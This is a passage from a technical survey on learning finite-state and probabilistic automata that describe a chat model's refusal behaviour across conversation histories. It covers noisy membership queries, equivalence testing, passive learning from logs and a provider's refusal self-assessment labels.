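Chen and colleagues tested 28 machines from textbook exercises. With a plain yes-or-no question, the language model answered 15.6% of queries wrongly, and L\* learned only 7.1% of the machines. Having the model reason first and then check its reasoning cut the errors to 4.4%, but L\* still learned only 42.9%. The three-state example shows why a low error rate still causes many failures. Its final table contains 37 different sequences, and if each label has an independent 4.4% chance of being wrong, all 37 are correct only about 19% of the time.

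Their algorithm, LAPR, uses counterexamples to find the errors. When a counterexample conflicts with the stored answers, LAPR uses a passive learner to fit a machine to a sample of the data, then relabels the stored answers to match that machine. In a comparison with short counterexamples, LAPR learned every machine under all three prompts tested. An older method that corrects an answer only when a counterexample contradicts it directly learned 83.3% of the machines, and L\* learned at most 66.7%.

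The distribution of errors matters as much as their number. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2022) examines systems whose wrong answers are fixed in advance. A version of L\* that uses random tests in place of equivalence queries tended to recover a machine closer to the original when the errors were scattered at random, but it did poorly when they followed a pattern. When a labeller mistakes an apology for a refusal, the error is patterned because the apology appears only after certain histories, so an auditor should not count on the learner to remove it.

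### Comparing histories when some labels are wrong

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, define a persistent error as a query for which the most probable answer is wrong. For such a query, taking a majority vote over more samples makes the wrong label more likely to win. Chen et al. asked GPT-4o-mini whether various binary numbers were divisible by three, repeating the question 30 times for each number. For several numbers, fewer than half the answers were correct.

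Their algorithm, CAPAL, decides whether two histories lead to the same state without trying to correct single labels. It extends both histories with the same *m* suffixes and calculates the share *D* of suffixes on which the labels disagree. Even when the histories lead to the same state, their labels disagree on a suffix if exactly one of the two is wrong. If each label is wrong with probability η, this happens with probability *p*₀ = 2η(1 − η), which is 9.5% for η = 0.05. Chen and colleagues call *p*₀ the noise floor. CAPAL merges the histories if *D* ≤ *p*₀ + τ, where the tolerance τ is √(ln(2/α) / (2*m*)) or a preset maximum, whichever is smaller. The parameter α limits the chance of separating two histories that belong together.

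A test based on the share of disagreements has trouble telling apart states that rarely differ. In the three-state example, Wary and Locked give different final labels for only 4 of the 39 suffixes with up to three messages. With 5% label errors, the expected disagreement is about 18%. Without a preset maximum tolerance, the threshold for 39 suffixes and α = 0.05 is about 31%, so CAPAL would usually merge the two states at first and need a counterexample to separate them. Setting the maximum below 8 points would separate them more often but would also split more states by mistake.

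CAPAL's main guarantee therefore relies on perfect equivalence queries. If the error rate is also below one half, CAPAL finds the exact language with high probability after a number of equivalence queries proportional to the number of states. The table shows the percentage of machines that each algorithm learned exactly when GPT-4o answered the membership queries.

| How the language model answered | Wrong answers | L\* | Older correction method | CAPAL |
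|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 25.0 |
| After reasoning | 6.8 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| After reasoning and checking | 4.4 | 42.9 | 71.4 | 67.9 |
| After reasoning, with similar examples | 4.7 | 53.6 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
| Through a program it wrote once | 1.3 | 67.8 | 78.6 | 92.8 |

CAPAL did best in four of the five settings, but with the plain question it failed on three quarters of the machines. In a separate simulation with error rates up to 20%, a passive algorithm that used only the counterexamples became more efficient once about 18% of the answers were wrong.

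Chen and colleagues also tested CAPAL with equivalence queries that sometimes miss a counterexample. With a miss rate of up to 10%, CAPAL usually still succeeded in 80% to 95% of runs, and asking each query up to four times brought this close to 100%. However, the simulated misses were independent, and repetition would not turn up a counterexample that the tests are unlikely ever to contain.

In an audit, the same fallible judge would normally label the counterexamples too. But learning a small machine produces few of them, so a person could read those replies and supply the reliable labels that the method needs.

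CAPAL handles random variation from the chat model's sampling poorly. It stores the first answer to each query and never repeats the query, so a cell with a 30% compliance rate is permanently recorded as C in 30% of audits and as R in the rest. *CEDAR* (2026), which uses CAPAL to turn language instructions into automata for embodied agents, also keeps the first answer and gets its counterexamples from running the task.

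Treating the minority label as an error does not make the method work. If two states differ on a share *d* of suffixes, their expected disagreement is *p*₀ + *d*(1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate and *p*₀ is the disagreement that errors alone would produce. The factor (1 − 2η)² is 0.81 at an error rate of 5% but only 0.014 at 44%, the rate at which Opus 5 complied after an unrelated large request. The number of suffixes needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so the same comparison would take about 3,200 times as many suffixes at 44% as at 5%. CAPAL is suited to the judge's mistakes, but capturing the model's own randomness requires a machine that contains probabilities.

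### Learning the probabilities themselves

Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) present a method for learning Markov decision processes in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*. In a Markov decision process, the tester chooses each input, and the current state and input determine the probability of each next state. Each state has an output label. Their example is a faulty coffee machine that, after a coin and a button press, delivers coffee with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns to its initial state.

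The method requires that the input and the observed output together determine the next state, a rule that Opus 5 seemed to need. The machine can therefore represent variation in the model's earlier replies instead of treating it as noise. It captures only variation that changes a reply's label, so two refusals with different wording still lead to the same state.

A history is now a trace, an alternating sequence of outputs and inputs. Two traces are equivalent if they end with the same output and every continuation gives the same probabilities for the next output. A continuation must specify the intermediate replies as well as the messages. Tappler and colleagues prove that the Myhill–Nerode theorem still holds under this definition and that the smallest machine is unique.

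The first version of the algorithm queries the teacher for exact output probabilities. The second, L\*MDP, estimates them by running tests on the system, and its learned model converges to the correct one as it collects more data. In the experiments, L\*MDP produced more accurate models than IoAlergia, a passive algorithm for the same kind of model, from about the same amount of data. This supports letting the learner choose its own conversations, although none of the systems tested was a chat model.

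An auditor cannot use convergence in the limit to decide when to stop. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) describes the method's tests as sound approximations. It also cites a 2026 research agenda in which it is still an open problem whether automata learning can give guarantees for quantitative systems from a limited number of samples. An auditor can calculate how accurate each estimated rate is, but not yet how likely the whole learned machine is to be correct.

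Replicating a trace also takes more conversations than replicating an input sequence, because the tester cannot choose the replies. Opus 5 did not refuse the large request outright in 42.5% of conversations, so collecting 56 such replicates takes about 132 conversations on average. If a trace contains five earlier replies that each had a probability of one half, 56 replicates take about 1,800 conversations. L\*MDP wastes fewer conversations by using its current model to choose the inputs most likely to reach the state being tested. Continuing stored transcripts would also help, if the tester stores many different ones.

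### When the model changes during the audit

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's experiment carry no such guarantee.

An update in the middle of an audit can look like an effect of history. Suppose a tester runs all the queries for fresh conversations on Monday and all those that follow a refusal on Friday. If the provider changes the model on Wednesday, the learner may wrongly conclude that a suffix distinguishes the two histories and add a state that never existed. Running the queries in random order prevents this, because the update then affects all cells about equally, although the estimated rates are still a mixture of two models.

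Random order also lets the tester detect some model updates without running extra conversations. If the tester collects 56 replicates in each of 40 cells, the first and second halves of the audit contain 1,120 conversations each. By Hoeffding's inequality, that is enough to detect a change of about 8 points in the average compliance rate. A smaller change could go unnoticed, as could an update that raised compliance in some cells and lowered it in others. To check a single cell for a 5-point change, the tester would need 2,952 replicates before the update and another 2,952 after it.

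The judge can change as well. Chen and colleagues list judge errors that vary with the prompt's context as an open problem for CAPAL, and a provider's update to the judge model could also change its errors. A changed judge is easier to correct for than a changed chat model. The auditor can store every reply and relabel them all with one version of the judge, but cannot collect new replies from a chat model that the provider has replaced.

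## Approximating the equivalence query by testing

A hypothesis always fits the answers the learner has already collected, so only new conversations can show that it is wrong. In the three-state example, the two-state hypothesis that merges Wary with Locked fails on hhbg, because it predicts that the system will answer the final borderline request, but the system refuses. An auditor has to find such a sequence by running conversations. The methods for doing this differ in how many conversations they need and in what the auditor may conclude if no mismatch appears. They are easiest to compare on a system that always gives the same reply to the same conversation, like the one in the example.

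### Why no set of tests is enough

Frohme credits the impossibility result for black boxes to Moore (1956). *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why testing cannot establish equivalence. Suppose the longest test has *N* messages. A system that matches the hypothesis for the first *N* messages of every conversation and behaves differently afterwards would still pass every test. An auditor whose tests stop at turn 50 therefore cannot rule out a lock that takes effect at turn 51.

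Without further assumptions, a passed test suite proves only that the machine matches the system on the sequences tested, as *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (2026) notes. To conclude more, the auditor has to make an assumption about which conversations matter (for random testing) or how complicated the system is (for conformance testing).

### Random testing

The simplest method is to draw sequences at random and compare the replies with the predictions. If all four-turn sequences are equally likely, each test has a 1 in 81 chance of being hhbg. The chance that *n* tests include it is 1 − (80/81)ⁿ, which reaches 95% at 242 tests, or 968 user messages.

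Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, turned random testing into a guarantee. She had in mind a human expert who can classify examples but cannot reliably judge a whole hypothesis. Let *d* be the probability that a random test gets different outputs from the hypothesis and the system. The auditor chooses two small numbers, ε and δ, and wants *d* to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A hypothesis that meets this standard is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) gives the number of tests that replace the *i*-th equivalence query, rounded up to a whole number:

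*q*ᵢ = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

If the hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of the tests, the chance that *q* tests all miss the error is at most (1 − ε)^*q*, which is less than e^(−ε*q*). The formula for *q* makes this at most δ/2ⁱ for the *i*-th hypothesis. Adding δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on gives at most δ, so the guarantee holds however many hypotheses the learner proposes. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) combines this test with the L# algorithm to learn models of Sancus, a security architecture for embedded devices.

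With ε = δ = 0.05, the first equivalence query takes 74 tests and the second takes 88. If the tests are four-turn sequences, 74 of them miss hhbg about 40% of the time. The auditor would then accept the two-state machine and report that it is at least 95% accurate. The report would be correct, since the machine is wrong on only one of the 81 sequences, or 1.2%. Lowering ε to 0.01 raises the first query to 369 tests, which miss hhbg only about 1% of the time.

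Angluin describes a more extreme case, in which the learner must identify a secret binary string of length *n*. With equivalence queries alone, this can take 2ⁿ − 1 queries. A PAC learner needs a number of random samples that grows only in proportion to *n*, because it is allowed to name the wrong string. If the right string never appeared in the samples, it is probably rare enough that the mistake stays within the allowed error.

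Whether Locked is rare depends on how the auditor draws the tests. The last row of the table imitates ordinary traffic, with invented proportions.

| Random test conversations | Share that expose Locked | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Four turns, all input classes equally likely | 1 in 81 | 242 |
| Ten turns, all input classes equally likely | about 1 in 4 | 11 |
| Ten turns, with 98% benign, 1% borderline and 1% disallowed messages | about 1 in 37,000 | about 110,000 |

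The same two-state machine is 98.8% accurate on the first distribution, 74.4% on the second and 99.997% on the third. Long tests work well here because Locked is permanent. Once a conversation contains two disallowed requests with no benign message between them, any later b followed directly by g exposes the error. Longer tests would help less with a state that lasts only one turn.

A PAC guarantee for ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that the learned model is accurate for a user who keeps sending disallowed requests. An auditor who reports ε and δ should also report the test distribution and oversample the input classes that matter most.

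### Conformance testing

Conformance testing uses the hypothesis to choose the tests. The classic version is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow developed independently. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, write its test suite as *P* · *I*^(≤*k*+1) · *W*. Each test joins three parts:

- a history from the state cover *P*, which contains one route to each state of the hypothesis;
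- any sequence of up to *k* + 1 inputs, including the empty one;
- a suffix from *W*, a set that contains a distinguishing suffix for every pair of hypothesis states.

The auditor assumes that the system has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis. If the assumption is true and every test passes, the hypothesis matches the system on all sequences, however long.

For the two-state hypothesis, *P* contains ε and h, and *W* contains only g. With *k* = 1, the middle part can be empty, one of three single messages or one of nine pairs. That makes 2 × 13 × 1 = 26 tests, one of which joins h, hb and g into hhbg. Any system with at most three states that differs from the hypothesis fails at least one of these tests. Four of the tests are duplicates and seven are beginnings of longer tests, so 15 conversations with 54 user messages cover all 26. With *k* = 0, there are eight tests, none longer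 than three messages, and they miss the error.

The guarantee holds because the system replies differently to g after ε and after h, so these histories lead to two different states. If the system has at most three states, at most one other state remains, and a single message from one of the first two must lead to it. Trying every possible second message then covers every transition out of every state, and sending the suffix g afterwards checks whether the system replies as predicted.

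The suite grows quickly with the number of input classes. With 20 classes and *k* = 3, the same formula gives 2 × (1 + 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000) = 336,842 tests.

### What to assume about unseen states

A small *k* is also hard to justify. Vaandrager and Melse point out that the number of states in a black box usually can't be sensibly bounded, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double it. They propose assuming instead that every state can be reached by at most *k* inputs after one of the histories in a chosen set, usually the state cover. Systems that satisfy this assumption can be much larger. With the histories ε and h, they can have up to seven states for three input classes and *k* = 1, and up to 16,421 for 20 classes and *k* = 3.

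Vaandrager and Melse prove that the W-method covers all these systems without extra tests, as do the related Wp and HSI methods. The 26 tests are therefore sufficient even if the system has more than three states, provided that each state is at most one message away from a fresh conversation or from a first disallowed request. The H, SPY and SPYH methods do not always cover all these systems.

This assumption is easier for an auditor to discuss, since it concerns how many messages it takes to trigger something new. It also shows what the tests can miss. For example, the 26 tests would miss a lock that takes effect only after four disallowed requests in a row, because no test contains more than three. Moore's combination lock machines are the extreme case. If a behaviour appears only after one exact sequence of ten messages from 20 classes, a tester who sees only the outputs may have to try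 about ten trillion sequences.

These results are for deterministic systems. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, November 2026) extends the W-method and derives complete suites for non-deterministic automata and for automata with whole-number weights. For a chat model, the weights would be probabilities, which an auditor can only estimate, so a theorem that assumes exact answers would not apply directly.

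### Smaller and randomised suites

The last equivalence query often takes the most tests, because no mismatch ends the testing early. For the correct three-state machine, *P* contains ε, h and hh, and *W* contains g and bg, so the W-method with *k* = 1 gives 78 tests. For the longest middle parts, the Wp-method uses only the suffixes that identify the state predicted by the hypothesis. The suffix g is enough for Open and bg for Locked, while Wary needs both. This leaves 56 tests with the same guarantee.

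Randomised versions keep the three-part structure but draw each part at random, with no fixed limit on the length of the middle. Kruger and colleagues report that these versions often find counterexamples faster than complete suites do, although they guarantee full coverage only in the limit. In the two-state example, a random choice between ε and h, followed by two random messages and then g, produces hhbg with probability 1/18. A 95% chance of finding it requires 53 such tests, compared with 242 unstructured ones. Two auditors who use the same randomised method may still learn different machines.

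Kruger and colleagues also restrict the inputs in the middle part. One of their rules drops inputs that, in the hypothesis, never change the state or only lead to a dead end. Dropping two of a coffee machine's four inputs reduced a suite from 112 tests to 12. The rule still allows every input in the last two positions of the middle part. If only two of the 20 input classes changed the state of a two-state hypothesis, the rule would reduce the 336,842 tests to 5,642.

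Leaving inputs out of the test suite helps only if the remaining ones are enough to reach the unseen states. Nobody can check this in advance, so Kruger and colleagues combine several restricted suites with the full one and gradually favour those that have produced counterexamples. They tested this on 23 models of components in lithography machines, with 25 to 289 states. The combination learned 12 of the models in at least 80% of runs, while the ordinary randomised suite did so for three. The gain on small and medium-sized models was limited, and in the experiments the method began choosing between suites only once a hypothesis had five states. A refusal machine small enough to read would probably be fully learned before the method had found which suite to favour.

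### Using knowledge of error outputs

In *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, the same three researchers extend the early stop at persistent errors to tests, cutting each test after the first error that the hypothesis predicts. They prove that the shortened suite keeps the original guarantee if errors do persist. In a toy version of TLS, this removes the last message from each of seven tests.

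The tester can save more with a reference, a small automaton that describes which sequences do not lead to errors. If the reference is correct, the tester can stop just before an error, so only one of the seven tests remains. On a lithography model with 115 states, a learner with a complete and correct reference needed 8,368 symbols on average, counting messages and resets. Without a reference, a learner that stopped at errors had found 73 states when it used up its budget of one million symbols, and ordinary L# had found 27.

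For TLS, the researchers wrote references by hand from the public specification and also had ChatGPT-5 construct some from it. A learner that treats the reference only as a hint finds the right machine even if the reference is wrong, but on TLS it usually performed about the same as a learner without one. Trusting the reference saves more but is riskier. When the researchers altered four transitions in a correct reference, a learner that trusted the reference's predicted errors returned a wrong machine in 55.6% of runs. The handwritten references predicted errors correctly but omitted some. They caused no mistakes when a learner trusted only the predicted errors, but when it also assumed the references were complete, every run returned a wrong machine.

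In a chat audit, the closest match to such errors is a filter block. If five of the 20 input classes always caused a block and the others never did, ending each test at the first block would reduce the 336,842 tests to about 145,000. Using a reference is harder to justify. A learner that took "the model always refuses disallowed requests" as background knowledge would skip the conversations that could reveal an exception.

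### Other places to look for counterexamples

An auditor who has recorded conversations can label them and compare them with the hypothesis before running new ones. Where they disagree, the auditor can rerun the sequence on the current model. However, ordinary records are unlikely to contain unusual behaviour. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) cites earlier work by the same researchers, in which passive learning from random sequences needed a much larger data set than active learning to cover the same behaviour. In the invented traffic above, only one conversation in 37,000 would expose Locked. Records of people deliberately testing a model's limits would probably be more useful.

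For small neural networks, the search can also use the internal state. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) groups a network's internal states into regions, which gives a rough automaton to compare with the hypothesis. When the two disagree on a sequence, the method runs the network on it to see which is wrong. If the hypothesis is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample, and if the rough automaton is wrong, the method divides the regions further. Eventual agreement between the two does not prove that the hypothesis matches the network. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which an outside auditor of a commercial chat model doesn't have.

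A language model could inspect the hypothesis and suggest sequences of input classes that might be counterexamples, but there appears to be no published study of this. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by making the language model the learner. The model tries to work out a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, and a teacher that knows the correct answer computes strings on which the model's proposal is wrong. With this feedback and added steps for reflection and repair, success on the hardest tasks rose from 3.2% under standard prompting to 38.1% in one benchmark, and from 38.9% to 74.1% in another. These results are evidence that language models can use counterexamples, but not that they can find them in a black box.

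Trying the idea would carry little risk because the auditor runs every suggested sequence on the real system. A poor suggestion wastes a few conversations but cannot by itself add a false state to the machine. The suggested sequences can't count towards the number of tests the PAC guarantee requires, because they are not drawn at random from the test distribution.

### Confirming a mismatch

When a chat model samples its replies, a single mismatch may be due to chance. Suppose the auditor is testing the correct three-state machine, and each label has an independent 2% chance of differing from the prediction. All the labels in 74 four-turn tests would match only about once in 400 attempts. The PAC test would therefore nearly always reject the correct machine, and the learner might then add a false state.

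Before passing a mismatch to the learner, the auditor should check the label with a second judge or by reading the reply, then repeat the sequence in fresh conversations, without counting the original run. If each final label has a 10% chance of deviating from its usual value, a majority vote over five new runs is wrong less than 1% of the time. An auditor who checks many mismatches needs more runs for each, because every check adds a chance of false confirmation.

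Chance can also hide a real error. If the system in Locked answered 10% of borderline requests, a single run of hhbg would miss the difference 10% of the time, and the 26 tests would no longer be certain to find it. When the hypothesis predicts a compliance rate between 0 and 1, no single reply can contradict it, so every test needs its own replicates. With 56 replicates, enough to detect the 36.5-point effect that Jordan measured on Opus 5, the small suite grows from 15 conversations to 840, and the 336,842 tests become almost 19 million. Henry and colleagues mention the need to repeat tests for accuracy as one reason learning a whole system may be impractical. An auditor could run each test once or twice and save the full set of replicates for suspicious results, but this will reliably find only states that change the reply most of the time.

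## Learning from recorded conversations

A provider that stores millions of conversations could try to learn a finite-state machine from them before sending new queries. Passive learning takes a fixed collection of labelled sequences, called traces, and searches for a small machine that could have produced them. It needs no resets or equivalence queries, but the learner cannot test how the model would have answered a different message.

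### From traces to a prefix tree

Suppose a log of the three-state system from the earlier sections contains these six conversations.

| User messages | Labels of the replies |
|---|---|
| b g | C C |
| h b g | R C C |
| h g g | R R R |
| h h b b g | R R C C R |
| h h g b g | R R R C R |
| h h h b g | R R R C R |

The learner first arranges the recorded conversations in a prefix tree. Each node stands for one beginning that occurs in the log, and two conversations share a path until they diverge. This tree has 18 nodes, including the root, which stands for a fresh conversation. It reproduces the log exactly but predicts nothing about conversations that aren't in the log.

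To generalise, the learner merges nodes whose recorded futures look alike. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) explains that one merge can force others. If two merged nodes each have a transition with the same input and output, the nodes those transitions lead to must also merge, because the machine can have only one next state for a given state, input and output. The algorithms differ mainly in how they test whether two futures are alike.

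RPNI, which dates from the early 1990s, has the simplest rule. It takes the nodes in order, shortest first, and merges each one with the first existing state where the merge contradicts no recorded output. In the example, it merges b with the root, which then inherits the answer C to a borderline request, g. The node h cannot join the root, because g gets R after h, so h becomes a second state. The node hh can join neither, because either merge would give a later g both C and R, so hh becomes the third state. The remaining nodes fit into these three states, and the result is the correct machine.

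Six conversations with 23 user messages were enough here, while L\* needed at least 21 conversations. But someone who already knew the machine picked the six. If the user in the third conversation had left after h g, the log would not show what follows, and RPNI would merge that node with the root because nothing contradicted the merge. The learned machine would still have three states, but it would wrongly predict that a borderline request returns the system from Wary to Open.

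RPNI rejects a merge only when the merge would contradict the data. In its original form, it learns from strings that belong to a language and strings that do not, and without the second kind it would never reject a merge. A refusal log needs no separate negative examples, because a reply labelled R cannot also be labelled C. However, a single contradiction is enough to reject a merge, so RPNI is unsuitable for a model that samples its replies, where one chance refusal can block a correct merge. Von Berg and Aichernig note that RPNI fails on systems with random outputs.

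### Alergia's merge test

Alergia compares frequencies instead. Suppose the log contains *n*₁ visits to one node and *n*₂ to another, and a certain output follows *f*₁ and *f*₂ times. Alergia accepts the merge if

|*f*₁/*n*₁ − *f*₂/*n*₂| < √(½ ln(2/ε)) · (1/√*n*₁ + 1/√*n*₂)

for every output, and if the same holds for all continuations that the two nodes share. The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality and shrinks as the data grow. The parameter ε controls how readily the algorithm merges, and a smaller value means more merging.

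At AALpy's default of ε = 0.05, two nodes with 56 visits each stay separate if their rates differ by more than 36.3 points. That many visits would be just enough to detect the 36.5-point effect that Jordan measured on Opus 5. With 20 visits each, the difference must exceed 61 points. With seven or fewer each, the threshold is above 100 points, so Alergia merges the nodes even if the model always complied after one history and always refused after the other.

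IOAlergia is the right variant for refusals because it compares outputs separately for each input. Plain Alergia treats the whole trace as one random process, so it also models what users send next. If users tend to give up after a refusal, Alergia could create a state that describes the users rather than the chat model.

Von Berg and Aichernig tested several variants on a simulated car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door. From 200 random traces of 10 to 20 inputs, IOAlergia learned a machine with one state too few. A better variant's only mistake was to merge the state where the fault had occurred with the matching state of a working alarm. The model therefore lost information about how to reproduce the fault, which is what a tester would most want to know. An auditor looking for a rare locked state should expect the same kind of error.

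They also sketch a learner for deterministic systems with some wrong labels. It accepts a merge that produces contradictory outputs unless that many would be improbable at the estimated error rate. Given the same traces and an error rate of 1%, it recovered the correct machine for an alarm without the fault. This learner could handle scattered mistakes by a judge model, but it would also leave a real 1% exception out of the machine.

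### Merging by the last symbol

The largest comparison of passive learners on language-model agents uses a much simpler merge rule. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) collected runs from twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers or serve customers. They reduced each message to an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and built a prefix tree. They then merged all nodes reached by the same activity, regardless of what came before it.

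The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states because the rule always creates one state per activity plus a start state, and the datasets have between 6 and 42 activities. A small machine is therefore not evidence that the agents behave simply. Each machine is essentially a table of which activity follows which, and its predictions almost exactly match those of a model that uses only the previous activity.

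On five datasets, knowing the previous activity reduced the average uncertainty about the next one from 2.44 bits to 0.93. A model that combined the machine's state with up to seven previous activities reduced it to 0.73 bits, so earlier activities carried information that the last-symbol machine discards.

Cho and colleagues compare this rule with RPNI, which produced up to 63,897 states, and with Alergia, which needed between one and six times as many states as their method. The RPNI figures are weak evidence of how RPNI would perform on refusal logs. RPNI accepts every merge that the data do not contradict, and the agent traces contain no contradictions because they record only what happened, so RPNI should end with a single state. EDSM, a related algorithm that scores possible merges, did end with one. The RPNI implementation instead left the tree nearly unmerged, and on most datasets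 it stopped at a two-minute time limit.

Cho and colleagues attribute Alergia's extra states to a test that becomes stricter with more data and separates states that have the same possible continuations but different probabilities. They consider this a disadvantage, but in an audit of refusals, these differences in probability are often what the auditor is looking for.

The machines helped predict which runs would fail. A classifier using features such as how often the agent visited each state and how unusual its transitions were reached an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.94 on eight datasets of real runs. AUROC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random failed run above a random successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Whether the machine could replay a run had no predictive value. In one like-for-like comparison on a coding agent, features tied to the machine's states gave 0.813,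 and sequence features computed without the machine gave 0.793. Much of the predictive power therefore seems to come from the runs themselves rather than from the machine.

### One machine for four language models

Three of the datasets come from a customer-service benchmark in which GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same tasks. For each dataset, Cho and colleagues built one machine from the traces of all four models, and it could completely replay every model's new runs. They conclude that, within these tasks, the surrounding software shapes the structure of the behaviour more than the language model does.

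This is plausible for agents that share tools and instructions. An agent usually has to look up a booking before changing it, whichever model runs it. The machines also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled real ones, so they did not accept just any sequence.

But the perfect score is weak evidence for the conclusion. The machine contains nearly every pair of consecutive activities that any of the four models produced, and replay fails only on a pair the machine lacks. A stricter test is to build the machine from one model's runs and replay another's. This gave an average replayable share of 96.2% for the airline tasks, 97.2% for retail and 99.0% for telecom. The models are similar by this measure too, but two models can share a machine and still differ in how often each transition occurs or in how the next activity depends on those before the latest one.

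For refusals, the differences that matter are in how often models change their answers. If a machine's only symbols are "comply" and "refuse", any model that sometimes changes its answer and sometimes repeats it will eventually produce all four pairs of consecutive labels. The same machine would then replay every such model perfectly, even if one model nearly always complies after a refusal and another almost never does.

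The last-symbol rule merges hb, which leads to Open, with hhb, which leads to Locked, because both end in an answered benign request. This happens even if each symbol records both the user's message and the label of the reply. The resulting machine has five states, two more than the correct one, and still cannot distinguish the two histories.

Remembering more turns does not solve the problem. For any window of *k* turns, h followed by *k* benign requests and hh followed by *k* benign requests end in the same *k* answered benign turns, but the next borderline request gets C in one case and R in the other. To keep these histories apart, a merge rule must compare their futures, and the log must contain the futures that differ.

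### States chosen in advance

Several other tools for agents also define their states before using data on how the agent continues. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), experts write a list of true-or-false conditions, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The tool removes impossible combinations, then estimates the probability of each transition from counts. In the paper's example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 times, so the estimated probability is 16.85%. *ProbGuard* uses the resulting chain to predict safety violations.

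*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) converts an agent's inputs and outputs into events and updates a Markov decision process while the agent runs. According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, it also relies on people to define the abstraction.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) presents a tool called TraceToChain, or Trace2Chain, that chooses the states automatically. It describes each step of a run by numerical features, groups similar steps into clusters, and treats each cluster as a state. The resulting machine again has one step of memory, so the tool also fits a version with two. It selects the longer memory only if the fit improves enough to justify the additional parameters. It then checks whether the chain predicts when runs succeed. The chains passed this check on held-out runs of simulated agents, but the paper leaves tests on real benchmark runs to future work.

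That comparison would take little effort and could check any refusal chain with fixed states, including the two-state chain of Simhi and colleagues. Failing the check would show that the chain keeps too little of the conversation's history, but a chain that passes could still miss a state like Locked, which may rarely appear in the log and which no fixed-length window can represent.

States fixed in advance can depend on events much earlier in the conversation if somebody writes the right condition. The state Locked, for example, is the condition that two disallowed requests have occurred with no benign request between them. An expert who included this condition could estimate its effect from a log by counting. But the purpose of learning the machine is to find that condition, so this approach suits rules the auditor already suspects.

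### Letting a language model write the alphabet

ATLAS, the tool of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, fixes the symbols before learning but lets Alergia find the states. A language model prepares the traces in three stages:

1. It reads the interactions from all the runs and proposes categories for the agent's actions and for what the agent observes in response.
2. It merges categories that mean the same thing, which gives a shorter common list.
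3. It goes through each run again and assigns every step a pair of categories from that list. If its output is malformed, the tool asks again.

Alergia then learns a Markov chain from the 20 labelled runs of each scenario. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues argue that this can recover hidden states, because the algorithm may keep two nodes separate if they have the same label but different futures. With 20 runs, it will seldom have enough data to do so. If ten runs pass through one node and ten through another, the default test separates them only when some frequency differs by more than 86 percentage points. Nodes with different labels never merge, so many of the chain's states probably just reflect the categories.

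The same pipeline could prepare a refusal log, with user messages in place of the agent's observations and replies in place of its actions. However, the language model that assigns labels in the third stage would need to label each user message without access to the reply. In the existing pipeline it is given the whole run, so with a chat log it might label a message "disallowed" because the reply was a refusal. The learned machine would then show a perfect but circular rule that the chat model refuses disallowed requests.

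### What a provider's logs contain

Providers have far more than 20 runs, and at least one already labels refusals. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to write a safety assessment. Claude then records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the type of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

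A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that the assessments add less than 2% to the computation needed for replies and are not included in the later conversation. The assessments therefore don't affect the behaviour they describe. If the provider keeps them in order, each conversation becomes a trace, with the type of harm as a rough input class and the refusal field as the output label.

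These labels would still need work. The assessment covers the whole conversation, so it may still report a harmful request after the user has moved on to a benign one. A learner that used this field as the input class would mistake part of the history for the current message. A separate judge could instead label each message on its own. The refusal field also allows only yes or no, so it misclassifies partial answers from a model such as Opus 5.

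The published accuracy figures also do not show whether the labels are good enough. On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of conversations were harmful, more than half of the flagged ones would be false positives. These figures also measure only how well Claude recognises harmful requests. According to 凤凰网, its training also rewarded correct reports of refusals, but that does not show how accurate the reports are.

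### What the logs leave out

Users rarely send the sequences that separate states. In the invented traffic with 98% benign, 1% borderline and 1% disallowed messages, only about one conversation in a million begins with h h b g. RPNI could find the Locked state from one such conversation if its label is correct. IOAlergia takes its counts from the original tree, and at the default setting it would need at least three conversations that begin this way. A large provider might have that many, but a log of 100,000 conversations almost certainly would not contain them.

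The conversations in a log also differ in ways that the symbols do not record, because each application has its own standing instructions and the provider updates its models. Mixing conversations from different applications or model versions creates the same false states as an update in the middle of an audit, but separating them leaves less data for each machine.

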